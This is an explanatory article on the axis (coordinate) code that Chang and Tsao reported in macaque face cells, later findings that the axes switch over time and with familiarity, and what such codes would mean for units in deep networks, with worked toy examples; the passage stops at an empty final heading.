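# Coordinate codes in face cells and in the units of deep networks

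## The 2017 proposal and what would confirm it

Brains and artificial neural networks both turn an input, such as a picture, into a large set of numbers. In a brain, the numbers are the firing rates of neurons, meaning how many electrical pulses each neuron sends per second. In an artificial network, they are the outputs of its units, which are small pieces of arithmetic loosely modelled on neurons. Neuroscientists and AI researchers both find it hard to tell what any one of these numbers stands for. The numbers may be coordinates. Each cell or unit would then measure how far the input lies along some direction in a space of possible inputs, and a few hundred such measurements together would specify the input.

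Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, described such a code in monkeys' face cells, neurons in the temporal lobe that fire far more to faces than to other things. They reported that each cell's firing rate is proportional to a face's position along a single axis of a "face space", in which every face is a point. They end the abstract by guessing that other objects might have "analogous metric coordinate systems".

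Tsao took the idea a step further in the press release, which ran as Medical Xpress' *Researchers decipher the enigma of how faces are encoded in the brain* (2017). The approach, Tsao said, could help to find out "how units in deep networks encode other things, such as objects and sentences". (A deep network is an artificial network with many layers. Nearly all current AI runs on them.)

The whole proposal consists of one sentence in an abstract and one to the press, and neither reports a result. In the paper, Chang and Tsao did run a small test on a network they had trained to recognise 500 people, and an axis code fitted its final units better than the main alternative did. But they ran no tests with objects or sentences, and they were fairly cautious even about objects. Objects differ from one another much more than faces do, so it may be hard to align them and give them common coordinates.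 Earlier recordings also supported a rival account, in which cells respond to fragments of shape. Tsao later wrote in Scientific American's *How the Brain Reads Faces* that the code might extend to the rest of the inferotemporal cortex, the object-recognition area that contains the face cells, but that this was still being tested.

### Units, spaces and projections

A network computes in layers. Each unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. In a convolutional network, the standard design for images through the 2010s, an early unit takes its input from a small patch of the picture, and the network applies the same weights to every patch. Later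 layers combine the patches into larger patterns. A language model turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers. Its layers revise each list using the words around it, and the model uses the revised lists to predict the next piece.

A vector is a list of numbers, and one with 50 entries marks a point in a 50-dimensional space. Projecting a point onto an axis measures how far along the axis it lies. The calculation is a dot product, which multiplies each of the point's entries by the matching entry of the axis and adds the results. Tsao compares projection to the sun casting a flagpole's shadow on the ground.

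Chang and Tsao's face space has 50 dimensions. Of these, 25 describe shape (the positions of the eyes, mouth, hairline and so on) and 25 describe surface appearance after differences in shape are removed. They found these dimensions by principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. The first few components usually account for most of the variation.

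In this notation an axis code is one short equation, which *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* gives as r = c·f + c₀. Here f is the vector of face features, r is the cell's response, c₀ is a constant, and c is the cell's preferred axis. An experimenter who knows f and r for many faces can estimate c by linear regression, which finds the weights that make the squared errors of prediction as small as possible. The usual score is the variance explained:

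R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the responses from their mean)

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average response. The score should come from stimuli not used in the fit.

Regression can also predict the features of a face from the responses of many cells. Neuroscientists call this a decoding model, and AI researchers call a linear decoder a linear probe. A decoder tests a population, whereas an encoding model, which predicts responses from stimuli, can test a single unit.

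### Three units and two faces

Suppose two numbers describe every face, its width and the darkness of its complexion, both measured relative to the average face at (0, 0). Three units respond to these faces. Each unit's response is a baseline of 5 plus the dot product of the face with the unit's preferred axis. Unit A responds to width alone, while units B and C respond to combinations of width and complexion.

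| Unit | Preferred axis | Response to face F, at (3, 1) | Response to face G, at (−1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| C | (−0.6, 0.8) | 4.0 | 8.8 |

For face F, unit B computes 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, and the baseline brings this to 7.6.

Someone who has only the three responses to F can work out the face. With the baseline subtracted, the responses of A, B and C are 3, 2.6 and −1. Adding B and C cancels the width and leaves 1.6 × complexion = 1.6, so complexion is 1. Subtracting C from B cancels the complexion and leaves 1.2 × width = 3.6, so width is 3. Unit A's response agrees with this width and isn't needed here, but the extra measurement would be useful if the cells were noisy.

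Face G is narrow and much darker than F, and no person would confuse the two, but unit B responds to both with 7.6. The step from F to G is (−4, 3), and its component along B's axis is 0.6 × (−4) + 0.8 × 3 = 0. The step therefore lies in B's null space, the set of changes that don't alter B's response. In two dimensions the null space is a line. For the real cells it has 49 dimensions, because they project 50 dimensions onto one, as Tsao points out in Caltech's *Cracking the Code of Facial Recognition*. So B cannot be a detector for face F, however strongly it responds to it, although the three units together locate both faces exactly.

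### Five claims that go under one name

The toy population has several properties, but real populations may have only some of them. Much of the disagreement about coordinate codes comes from treating evidence for one property as evidence for all of them.

Claim 1 is that the coordinates can be decoded linearly from the population. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) explains that researchers often use only linear decoders because they assume a single downstream neuron or layer could do the same decoding. The claim fails if the best linear decoder does badly on new stimuli. If a nonlinear decoder then does well on the same activations, the information is present but not in a format that a linear decoder can read.

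*Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (2018) warns that good performance by a single model does not constrain theory much. Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary on *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, objected that the monkey study did not specify what would count as failure, and asked whether a space built from pictures of round fruit would have done as well. They added that linear decoding can succeed on units that are not important to the function under study. Any test on a network therefore needs a similar comparison, for instance with an untrained copy of the network or an irrelevant space.

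Claim 2 is that each unit's response changes along one axis and is flat across its null space. The alternative is usually an exemplar code, in which a unit responds most to one stored example and less to anything further away. Claim 1 does not imply claim 2. Chang and Tsao simulated 2,000 cells with exemplar codes and found that the leading principal components of the whole population were almost linear in face space, although no single cell was as close to linear. A linear decoder would have done well on those cells, but it would have been wrong to conclude from this that each cell encoded an axis.

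Claim 2 would be refuted if a unit's response changed systematically as the stimulus moved at right angles to the unit's preferred axis. A steady ramp along the axis is not enough to confirm the claim, because the same unit can have a hump-shaped response at right angles to it. The ramp need not be straight. It may have a threshold or level off at the top, as long as the response depends only on the stimulus's projection onto the axis.

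Claim 3 is that the code preserves distances, so that distances between activations are proportional to distances between stimuli. This is the strict sense of "metric". Chang and Tsao seem to have meant a looser sense, that face cells measure faces and later areas identify them. The toy population meets the looser sense but narrowly misses the strict one. One step in width changes its three responses by a total distance of √1.72, about 1.31, while one step in complexion changes them by √1.28, about 1.13. With nine more copies of unit A, the readout would still be perfect, but a step in width would change the responses nearly three times as much as a step in complexion.

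Unequal steps of this kind would refute the claim if everyone agreed on which distances to preserve. The distance between two faces in the experimenter's parameters may not match how dissimilar people judge them to be. Research on face space has long given distance a perceptual meaning. *A Flexible Neural Representation of Faces in the Human Brain* describes work in which a face's direction from the average face represents its identity and its distance from the average represents its distinctiveness.

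Claim 4 is that the units' own axes match meaningful factors, so that one unit encodes width, another encodes complexion, and a person could label each one. Distances between response patterns cannot establish this. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, show that the cells' tuning determines these distances, but that different sets of tuned cells can produce the same distances. For example, rotating all the patterns together changes what each cell responds to without changing the distances.

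The monkey result does not support claim 4 either. According to Caltech, single face cells do not correspond to nameable features, and each one codes a more abstract direction that combines several. Anyone who cites the face cells as a reason to expect readable units in a network is relying on an interpretation that Caltech rejected at the time. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, likewise caution that interpretable features in networks do not line up perfectly with units. The claim would be refuted if the units' axes were no closer to the meaningful factors than randomly chosen axes are. This test requires a list of factors drawn up in advance, because a patient observer can find a name for almost any direction after the fact.

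Claim 5 is that the axes stay fixed across kinds of stimulus and over time. This can be tested by estimating a unit's axis twice, from different stimuli or in different time windows, and checking whether the two estimates differ by more than noise would explain. In monkeys, the estimates do differ this much. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (Shi, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found that a face cell's axis for faces departs from its axis for other objects about a tenth of a second after the picture appears. A network that processes an image in a single forward pass has no time windows to compare, so the test there is whether an axis fitted on one set of images predicts the responses to another.

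### The axis that every unit has already

Claim 2 can be read in a way that makes it necessarily true. If x is the activations of the previous layer and w is a unit's weights, the unit's activation is g(w·x + b), where b is a constant and g is the nonlinear function. The expression inside g is the equation of an axis code, with w as the preferred axis. The activation stays the same when any vector at right angles to w is added to x. This is true of every unit of this kind, whether the network is trained or has random weights, so it isn't a discovery about any of them.

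Shi and colleagues used this fact to check their analysis. They described their pictures by the principal components of one layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, so each unit in that layer has a single axis in the resulting space by construction. The analysis gave different axes for faces and objects in monkey cells but correlated axes in these units.

The open question is whether a unit also has a single axis in a small space of meaningful parameters, such as the 50 numbers that describe a face. An image is made from those numbers and then goes through several rounds of nonlinear processing to reach a late layer, so a straight line in the parameter space may not be straight in that layer's activation space.

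A little algebra shows how far apart the two questions are. Take a unit with an exemplar code, whose response falls with the squared distance between the face f and a stored face e:

r = −|f − e|² = 2e·f − |f|² − |e|²

The last term is constant. The rest is a weighted sum of f's coordinates and |f|², the squared distance of the face from the average. If the previous layer carries |f|² along with the coordinates, this exemplar unit is an exact axis unit with respect to that layer. With face F as the stored example, the unit's response to face G is minus the squared distance between the two faces, −25, which equals 2 × 1 − 17 − 10. So whether a unit has an axis code or an exemplar code depends on the space used to describe the stimuli.

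Tsao's suggestion therefore depends mostly on the choice of space. The experimenter has to choose the space before looking at the units and give it far fewer dimensions than there are stimuli, because a regression with as many free weights as stimuli will generally fit any set of responses. Chang and Tsao used 50 dimensions and 2,000 faces. When they replaced their shape and appearance dimensions with 50 principal components of the raw pixels, the axis model explained only about half as much of the variance in the same cells' responses.

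Computer vision had already supplied a good space for faces, in which nearly every point yields a realistic face and a small step yields a slightly different one. Objects have no such ready-made space, for the reason Chang and Tsao gave. Sentences are even harder, because nobody has a short set of numbers that can generate any sentence and allow small changes along one dimension while the others stay fixed. Without such a set, there is nothing to vary in the null-space test.

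## How the face-cell code was found in monkeys

Macaques have several face patches, small regions where face cells are concentrated. The patches show up on a brain scan, so an experimenter can aim an electrode at them. Chang and Tsao located them in two monkeys and recorded from single cells in the middle patches (ML and MF) and in the anterior medial patch (AM). Earlier work had suggested that AM is the last stage of face processing in the inferotemporal cortex.

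Cells in AM were hard to explain with an axis code. Tsao and Winrich Freiwald had found in 2010 that some of them fire to only a few of the people in a set of photographs, whichever way the head faces, which makes them look very much like detectors for particular people. These cells were the best evidence for an exemplar code in the face patches, but they would no longer support it if they too measured position along an axis.

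Chang and Tsao kept a cell only if it fired roughly twice as strongly to faces as to other objects. That left 205 cells, 106 in the middle patches and 99 in AM.

### Two thousand faces from two hundred photographs

The faces came from photographs of 200 people looking straight at the camera. Chang and Tsao marked 58 landmarks by hand on each photograph, following the outline of the face and its features. Each landmark has a horizontal and a vertical position, so 116 numbers describe a face's shape. They then warped each photograph until its landmarks matched the average positions, so that all 200 faces had the same shape and differed only in their patterns of light and dark. They call these patterns, 17,304 pixel values per face, appearance.

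The warping lines up the faces so that mixtures of the pictures still look like faces. Without it, a pixel that falls on one person's eyebrow may fall on another person's forehead, and the mixtures come out blurred.

Chang and Tsao ran principal component analysis separately on the shapes and the appearances to get the 25 dimensions of each. To make a new face from 50 numbers, they reversed the procedure, starting from the average face, adding the changes in appearance and then moving the landmarks. They generated 2,000 random faces this way, with a spread similar to that of the real faces, and removed the remaining correlations between dimensions.

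Each face appeared for 150 milliseconds, followed by a grey screen for another 150, while the monkey got juice for keeping its eyes on a small spot. Chang and Tsao showed every face three to five times for each cell. They counted the cell's spikes (electrical pulses) between 50 and 300 milliseconds after a face appeared, which gave them one average response per face.

### From spikes to an axis

To find a cell's preferred axis they used the spike-triggered average, or STA. The recipe is to multiply each face's 50 numbers by the cell's response to it, add up the results over all the faces, and divide by the total response:

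STA = Σ r(n)·f(n) / Σ r(n)

Here f(n) is the nth face and r(n) is the response to it. Unit B from the toy population, with a baseline of 5 and an axis of (0.6, 0.8), illustrates why this works. Suppose we show it four faces, each one step from the average, at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Its responses are 5.6, 4.4, 5.8 and 4.2, which add up to 20. The weighted widths sum to 5.6 − 4.4 = 1.2 and the weighted complexions to 5.8 − 4.2 = 1.6. Dividing by 20 gives (0.06, 0.08), which points in the same direction as the true axis. The method needs faces that are balanced around the average and dimensions that don't vary together. If the faces vary more in one dimension than in another, the STA is biased towards that dimension.

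Chang and Tsao next sorted the faces by their position along each cell's STA. In both the middle patches and AM, the responses formed a ramp, lowest at one end of the axis and highest at the other.

An exemplar cell can produce a ramp too. A unit that stores a wide face at (2, 0) and responds with 10 minus the distance to it gives 6 at (−2, 0), 8 at the average face (0, 0) and 10 at (2, 0), which is a straight ramp. It differs from an axis unit with the same ramp only when the face moves sideways. Its response drops to about 7.2 at (0, 2) and (0, −2), forming a hump that peaks at the average face, while the axis unit's response stays at 8.

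### Responses at right angles to the axis

So the decisive measurement is of responses at right angles to the STA. For each AM cell, Chang and Tsao generated 2,000 random directions perpendicular to the STA and averaged the cell's responses along the 300 in which the faces varied most. They used only the 25 appearance dimensions because AM cells are fairly insensitive to shape, which could have flattened the curves by itself. The curves were still nearly flat.

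But part of this flatness follows from how the STA is computed. For any direction v perpendicular to the STA, the sum of r(n) × (f(n)·v) over all the faces equals the total response times STA·v, which is zero. The responses used to compute the STA therefore cannot have an overall slope in any perpendicular direction. They could still have a hump, so the informative finding is that no clear one appeared.

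To see how big a hump to expect, Chang and Tsao simulated a cell for each recorded cell. Each simulated cell stored one of the real faces and matched the recorded cell in noise and sparseness (how few faces it responded to). In a second set, each simulated cell stored 81 pictures of one person, at nine angles and nine positions, and responded to the best match. Both sets had obvious humps, and the real cells were flatter than either.

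The same was true of the sparse cells. A sparse cell's response stays low over most of its axis and rises steeply near one end, but it barely changes in directions perpendicular to the axis. The abstract's statement that firing is "proportional" to position on the axis is therefore too simple for these cells, but their responses still depend on that position and not on the distance to a stored face. This also explains why some sparse cells respond strongly to several people who look nothing alike. These people's faces lie at about the same place on the cell's axis but far apart in its null space. Chang and Tsao call such faces metamers, by analogy with different mixtures of light that look like the same colour.

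A cell that stored a very distant exemplar would respond almost like an axis cell. If the stored face in the toy example is moved out to (10, 0) and the unit responds with 20 minus the distance, it gives 8, 10 and 12 along the width axis, the same slope as before, but moving two steps sideways lowers the response only from 10 to 9.8. With a little noise, nobody could tell this unit from an axis unit, and the difference shrinks as the exemplar gets further away, so no experiment can rule out exemplars at every distance. Chang and Tsao simulated exemplars twice as far from the average as a typical real face, which is further out than any of the 200 people they started with, and AM cells were still flatter across the axis than the simulated cells. The same was true when they simulated exemplar cells that weighted distance along the axis up to eight times as heavily as distance across it.

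Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, give a reason not to rule out the distant exemplar. They recorded from neurons in macaques' earlier visual areas and posterior inferotemporal cortex, but not in AM. A search algorithm altered synthetic images step by step to raise a neuron's firing. The experimenters then varied the final image in 10 to 20 perpendicular directions. After searches that raised firing strongly, 52% of the directions that affected the neuron gave bell-shaped curves and 12% gave ramps. After searches that raised it less, 25% gave bell-shaped curves and 36% gave ramps. A neuron's response could therefore ramp up across the images an experimenter used and peak somewhere beyond them. If AM cells behave this way, the axis model describes their responses to ordinary faces well but may fail for more extreme faces.

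### Faces made for one cell at a time

The flat curves couldn't have a slope because they came from the same responses as the STA. Chang and Tsao avoided this problem by making new faces while they were still recording. They computed a cell's STA, found the perpendicular direction in which appearance varied most, and generated a grid of 144 faces, with 12 steps in each direction. Then they showed the grid to the same cell. The new responses could have a slope across the axis, and if they did, the axis model would be wrong about that cell.

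They did this for 22 AM cells. Responses varied strongly along the STA, while the variation perpendicular to it was on average 8.5% as large. Faces at opposite ends of the perpendicular direction looked like different people, yet a cell fired at almost the same rate for both.

This is the best evidence in the paper, because it tested a prediction about faces the cell had never been shown, and the prediction could easily have failed. However, the grid varied the face along only one of the 49 directions perpendicular to the cell's axis in the full face space. The averaged curves cover the other appearance directions, but neither test of AM cells covers the directions in which only shape changes.

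### How well the axis predicts a response

To compare models, Chang and Tsao fitted them to responses to 1,900 faces and tested them on the other 100, which they had shown ten times as often to reduce noise. The axis model and the exemplar model both used the 50 face dimensions, and both could apply a simple curve to their output, so a threshold in a cell's response would not count against either model.

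No model can explain all the variance in a cell's responses, because a cell does not respond identically each time it sees the same face. Using half of a cell's trials to predict the other half explained about 72% of the variance, after a correction for the smaller number of trials, and this figure is called the noise ceiling.

| Predictor of the cell's responses | Variance explained, on average |
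|---|---|
| The cell's own responses on other trials | about 72% |
| One axis in the 50-dimensional face space | 57% |
| Distance to one exemplar in the same space | 42% |
| Axis in a space of "eigenfaces" (principal components of the raw pixels) | about 31% |
| 52 output units of a face-identification network | 30% |

The exemplar model was fitted to 32 cells. Its score of 42% is fairly good, which makes sense because an exemplar near the edge of face space produces a ramp. Chang and Tsao did not let the fit place the exemplar more than twice as far out as a typical face. Without that limit, the exemplar model could have matched the axis model as closely as needed. The 15-point gap between the two models is therefore evidence only against exemplars that could pass for a human face. The remaining gap, between 57% and 72%, is variance that a single axis misses.

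The network's low score should be interpreted with more caution. Chang and Tsao predicted each AM cell's responses from a random sample of output units in their small 500-person network. Adding units made the predictions worse, down to 18% with 200 units, because the regression began to fit noise. The axis model also had a large advantage because it received the 50 numbers used to build each test face, while the network had to work from the pixels.

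Most of that advantage disappeared when Tsao's group later tested the models on photographs of real faces. In *Explaining face representation in the primate brain using different computational models*, Chang, Egger and colleagues (2021) found that the shape-and-appearance model still predicted AM cells better than nearly all the other models. The exception was CORnet-Z, a network trained to classify objects other than faces, which did as well on some sets of faces and worse on others. Networks trained to identify faces again did poorly. One major reason was that their units respond less than AM cells do to things that don't help identification, such as lighting.

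### Rebuilding the face from the cells

Chang and Tsao also predicted faces from the cells' responses, which produced the pictures that appeared in the press. They fitted a linear decoder to the responses to 1,999 faces, used it to estimate the 50 numbers describing the one face left out, and drew the resulting face. With all 205 cells, the estimate was closer to the correct face than to any other in a random group of 40 about 75% of the time, where guessing would give 2.5%. When online volunteers were asked which of two faces looked more like the reconstruction, they chose correctly 88% of the time. This fell to 70% when the wrong face was the most similar of 39 alternatives.

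The middle patches were better for decoding shape, and AM was better for decoding appearance. With the number of cells held equal, decoding was better from a mixture of both than from either alone. Chang and Tsao also recorded the responses of 46 AM cells to faces in full profile. The cells' axes for appearance were similar to those for frontal faces, and a decoder with a single set of weights worked on both views. This is some support for fixed axes (claim 5), at least when a head turns.

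Chang and Tsao suggest why the brain might use axes. They trained a one-layer network to pick out one face from 200, giving it either axis units or exemplar units as inputs. With 200 inputs, exemplar units worked better when the face space had few dimensions, and the two were about equally good above six. With only ten inputs, or with a lot of noise, axis units worked better above three dimensions. An axis unit provides information about every face, whereas an exemplar unit is most useful for faces near its own example. The simulation shows that axes can be efficient for this task, but it can't show that efficiency is why monkeys have them.

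### What a cell's axis looks like

Press accounts made the code sound easier to interpret than it is. For example, the Simons Foundation's *Face Recognition Relies on Surprisingly Simple Code* (2017) says these cells encode features such as the distance between the eyes. A research paper, *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, makes the same mistake when it credits Chang and Tsao with finding "approximately 50 shared axes" that each capture a specific facial dimension.

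The experimenters used 50 dimensions to describe the faces. Each cell has its own axis, and on average a cell's response varied reliably with 6.1 of the 50 dimensions, with a range from 0 to 17. Each dimension is already a mixture of features. The first shape dimension, for instance, changes the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes together. A typical cell's axis combines several of these mixtures, which is why it has no everyday name.

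The figure of six also doesn't show that the cells come close to having one dimension each, because the count depends on how the experimenter sets up the dimensions. A cell's response varies with a single dimension if the dimensions are rotated so that one lies along that cell's axis, but it may vary with all 50 under a different rotation. Weak effects can also go undetected in noisy recordings. So the figure doesn't support claim 4, about meaningful factors. The closest thing to support in the data is the rough division between patches, with most middle-patch cells responding more to shape and most AM cells more to appearance.

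### Rossion and Taubert's objections

In their commentary, Rossion and Taubert complained that Chang and Tsao had refuted a straw man, because researchers in the field had never seriously believed in a "grandmother cell" that fires for only one person and had proposed population codes for faces decades earlier. The complaint is fair about the headlines but less fair about the experiment, which also tested broad exemplar tuning, where a cell responds to many faces but most strongly to one. Tsao told the Simons Foundation that this was the "vague intuition everyone tacitly shared about face cells". The models of object recognition that Chang and Tsao cite include units tuned this way.

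A more serious objection was the missing null hypothesis, which Rossion and Taubert illustrated with the round fruit. They asked whether a space with so many dimensions could produce any other result. The engineered faces partly answer this, since a slope or a hump across the axis would have counted against the model. The comparison with eigenfaces also partly answers it. Eigenfaces form a linear space too, built from the same 2,000 pictures, but their predictions were poor and barely improved when 100 were used instead of 50, so a large number of dimensions isn't enough. However, eigenfaces still describe faces, and Chang and Tsao didn't test the fruit. In the closest later test, Shi and colleagues found that the axes they fitted to a face cell's responses to other objects were uncorrelated with its axes for faces.

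Rossion and Taubert are right that successful linear decoding is weak evidence. *Adjudicating between face-coding models with individual-face fMRI responses* raises a similar problem for human brain scans, because faces differ in so many ways that successful decoding leaves the nature of the code unclear. Rossion and Taubert also wondered why pooling cells from two monkeys should improve decoding. Chang and Tsao acknowledge that they recorded the cells one after another, so the 75% figure describes a population assembled from separate recordings, not one that any brain used at one moment. These objections don't affect the tests on single cells.

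The last objection, from Rossion and Taubert, is that macaques are poor at telling individuals apart by face, need hundreds of training trials to do it even with their own species, and don't show the usual human difficulty with upside-down faces. They add that damage to both superior temporal sulci, where much of the monkey face network lies, hardly affects recognition of individuals but badly impairs the ability to judge where another animal is looking.

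The behavioural evidence is mixed. Parr, Heintz and Pradhan found that monkeys, unlike humans, do better with upright faces regardless of their expertise with that kind of face. *Individuation and holistic processing of faces in rhesus monkeys* reports that after untrained macaques got used to one face, a new individual's face renewed their reaction more strongly when the faces were macaques' than when they were other animals'. In *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, the monkeys identified familiar faces better than unfamiliar ones. Ramps also appeared again in AM when the same recordings used 1,000 artificial monkey faces, so the ramps don't depend on human faces.

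Chang and Tsao's monkeys only had to look at the screen, so the experiment could not show whether they use the code to recognise anyone. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* reports axis codes for objects at about 40% of recording sites in the human fusiform gyrus. Monkeys lack this region, which Rossion and Taubert consider critical for human face recognition. But the finding concerns objects in general, and the axes lie in a space of features taken from a deep network, so it doesn't show how people recognise one another.

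How Chang and Tsao measured a response matters more for Tsao's suggestion about deep networks than the doubts about monkeys' social skills do. They counted all of a cell's spikes over a quarter of a second and used the total as its response. If the cell's preferred axis changed during that time, the analysis would still have given a single STA, averaged over the whole period.

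## Later recordings that limit the single-axis account

Shi and colleagues, including Tsao, reported in *Nature* in March 2026 that a cell's preferred axis changes during that quarter of a second. They were trying to settle an older dispute over whether face patches process faces in a special way or like any other object. If face cells process all pictures the same way, each cell should have one axis, and it should be the same whether it is measured with pictures of faces or of other things.

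### One cell, two axes

They recorded from face patches ML and AM in three monkeys, using probes that pick up many cells at once. In the main experiment the monkeys looked at 1,525 photographs of human faces and 1,392 pictures of other objects, for 150 milliseconds each. Most of the figures below come from 151 cells in one monkey's ML, and the results were similar in the other recordings.

The comparison requires a space that contains both faces and objects, but the 50-dimensional face space contains only faces. So Shi and colleagues ran the pictures through AlexNet and used principal component analysis to reduce the activations of the 4,096 units in the late layer fc6 to 60 dimensions. They then fitted each cell's axis twice by linear regression, once from its responses to objects and once from its responses to faces.

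The object axes mostly pointed the same way, towards the part of the space where the faces lie. That makes sense for cells that respond more to faces than to objects, since they should also respond more to objects that are slightly like faces. But the same cells' face axes pointed in many different directions. The correlation between the cells' face and object weights was only 0.16 on the first dimension of the space and −0.07 on the second. Neither axis explained any of the variance in responses to the other kind of picture.

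One cell had opposite axes for objects and faces. The object axis explained 62% of the variance in its responses to objects, and the face axis explained 54% of the variance in its responses to faces. Each axis described the responses to its own category well, but no single axis could replace both.

### The switch at a tenth of a second

Shi and colleagues next fitted the axes in 20-millisecond windows. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, a cell's face axis was similar to its object axis. After about 100 milliseconds, the correlation between the two axes became negative. The change took less than 20 milliseconds and happened at about the same time across the population. The object axes did not change, but in 62% of ML cells and 57% of AM cells the face axis clearly reversed direction in the first two dimensions, so the faces that had made a cell fire most were now among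 those that made it fire least.

The toy population can show how this affects a decoder. A cell that responds like unit A at first and like unit C later would respond to face F with 8.0 and then 4.0, and to face G with 4.0 and then 8.8. A decoder trained on the early response estimates the width of a face by subtracting the baseline of 5, which gives the correct width of 3 for face F. The same subtraction gives −1 for the later response.

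Shi and colleagues trained linear decoders to reconstruct faces from either early or late responses. A decoder trained on one time window failed completely on the other, although the late responses gave reasonable reconstructions with their own decoder and the early responses gave somewhat poorer ones with theirs.

Besides the reversal, the cells became sensitive to new features. A reversal alone would add no information, because a decoder could flip the sign. In one example, the new direction ran from faces with close-set eyes, a sharp chin and a light complexion to faces with wide-set eyes, a round chin and a dark complexion. Across the population, 79 principal components explained 90% of the variance in the early responses to faces, while the late responses required 91. Early responses gave better reconstructions when Shi and colleagues used only a few cells, but late responses gave better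 ones when they used more. They conclude that the cells first help to detect a face and then help to tell one face from another.

The flat curves that Chang and Tsao measured are still valid, but this changes what they describe. Adding two linear responses gives another linear response. The imaginary cell's total response is 12.0 for face F and 12.8 for face G. This total has a single axis, (0.4, 0.8), and a perfectly flat null space, but the cell never had that axis at any point during its response. A real cell could have passed the 2017 test in the same way.

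Shi and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations for the switch. To test whether any strong response leads to a switch, they compared the 100 non-face pictures that drove the cells most with the 100 faces that drove them least. The non-face pictures produced a mean response 1.29 times as large, but only the faces produced a switch. They also tested whether the switch occurs because the cells tire after their first burst of spikes. In simulated cells with one axis, raising the firing threshold to mimic this fatigue left the axis almost unchanged. The switch also appeared when they replaced the AlexNet face space with one from a network trained to recognise faces.

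### What the AlexNet control can establish

An analysis could also find two axes in a cell that has only one. The 60 dimensions capture 80.9% of the variance in fc6 for objects but only 61.6% for faces. An axis fitted to objects could therefore predict responses to faces badly just because faces are unlike the pictures used in the fit.

To check whether the difference between faces and objects could by itself make the cells' face and object axes appear uncorrelated, Shi and colleagues analysed the 126 most face-selective units in fc6 as if they were cells. These units have a single axis in this space by construction, and their face and object axes were correlated. The cells' uncorrelated axes are therefore not an artefact of the difference between faces and objects.

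Because the single axis is built in, the control is not evidence that networks in general have fixed axes. It also doesn't show how a unit behaves in a space of face measurements or in one built from another layer. Testing a network for separate face and object axes requires a space that doesn't come from the layer under test.

Shi and colleagues question whether feedforward networks, in which signals pass once from input to output without loops, are sufficient models of the inferotemporal cortex. Many neuroscientists regard these networks as the best available models of it, and think that a single forward sweep explains most of how the brain recognises an object in the first 200 milliseconds. A clear picture of an isolated face should be an easy case for that theory, yet the code switches even then. Shi and colleagues suspect that the switch comes from recurrent connections, through which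 cells influence one another after their first response. These connections are probably local, because AM cells reverse later than ML cells and so can't cause the reversal in ML.

They also built a small recurrent network to see whether this could work. It had 100 units and followed the rule

h(t) = tanh(x(t) + W·h(t−1))

where x(t) is the input at step t, h(t) is the list of activations, W holds the weights of the connections between units, and tanh is a function that squashes each result to between −1 and 1. The network received the same input pattern twice, and training adjusted W until the activations at the second step were the input pattern reversed.

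In the trained network, a simple form of lateral inhibition, in which units suppress one another, was able to reverse an axis. For example, if we ignore the squashing, three faces that give a unit inputs of 1, 2 and 3 produce activations of 1, 2 and 3 at the first step. The unit's neighbours have similar tuning and respond about equally. If they then inhibit the unit twice as strongly as the input excites it, its activations at the second step are −1, −2 and −3, so the face that produced the highest activation now produces the lowest. Shi and colleagues trained the network to produce a reversal, so the result only shows that this mechanism is possible and isn't evidence that the monkeys' brains use it.

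A feedforward network has no second step to make such a switch, but it could still have separate axes for faces and objects. Faces and objects may activate different units in earlier layers, and a late unit would then respond to changes in a face along one direction and to changes in an object along another.

### Familiar faces leave the axis

A cell's axis also depends on whether the monkey knows the face. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (2024) compared responses to 1,000 unfamiliar monkey faces with responses to 36 familiar ones. The monkeys had seen most of the familiar faces in pictures and videos daily for at least a month, and knew the rest in person. The recordings came from AM and two face patches beyond it, one in the perirhinal cortex (an area important for visual memory) and one in the temporal pole.

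An axis estimated from only 36 familiar faces is noisy, so noise alone might explain a difference between the familiar and unfamiliar axes. As a control, the experimenters fitted another axis to 36 unfamiliar faces, then compared both axes with one fitted to the other 964 unfamiliar faces. In AM and the perirhinal patch, the familiar axis was less similar to the 964-face axis than the control axis was. The difference was much weaker in the temporal pole.

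The axes for familiar and unfamiliar faces matched at first, but began to differ after 105 milliseconds in AM and later in the perirhinal patch. Decoding again failed when the axes differed. A decoder trained on unfamiliar faces could read the features of familiar faces from early responses but did badly with late ones. A cell often responded most strongly to a familiar face that lay in the middle of its ramp for unfamiliar faces. An overall increase or decrease in firing can't move the peak there, so the cells weren't simply firing more or less to the faces the monkeys knew.

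Familiarity also had an earlier effect. As soon as AM cells began to respond, a decoder could distinguish familiar from unfamiliar faces with above-chance accuracy, even though the cells still had the same axes for both. Familiarity had shifted the population's responses in a direction at right angles to those that carried facial features. In the equation r = c·f + c₀, this shift changes the constant c₀ but not the axis c, which changes only later.

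The change in AM cells' axes for familiar faces seems to arise within the inferotemporal cortex, as does the switch that Shi and colleagues found. It doesn't seem to require the perirhinal cortex to recognise the face and send a signal back to AM. When the experimenters injected a drug that silences neurons into the perirhinal patch, AM cells responded more strongly or more weakly than before, but their axes for familiar faces still changed at the usual time.

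The 2024 paper suggests a reason for the change. A recurrent network can store memories so that a noisy or partial cue retrieves the whole memory. If the network stores faces in a perfectly linear code, the number it can hold grows only with the number of dimensions in the face space. Small nonlinear distortions let that number grow with the number of neurons, which is far larger. The argument is reasonable, but the experiment did not test whether the monkeys' memories depend on these distortions.

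### Rival descriptions of the same cells

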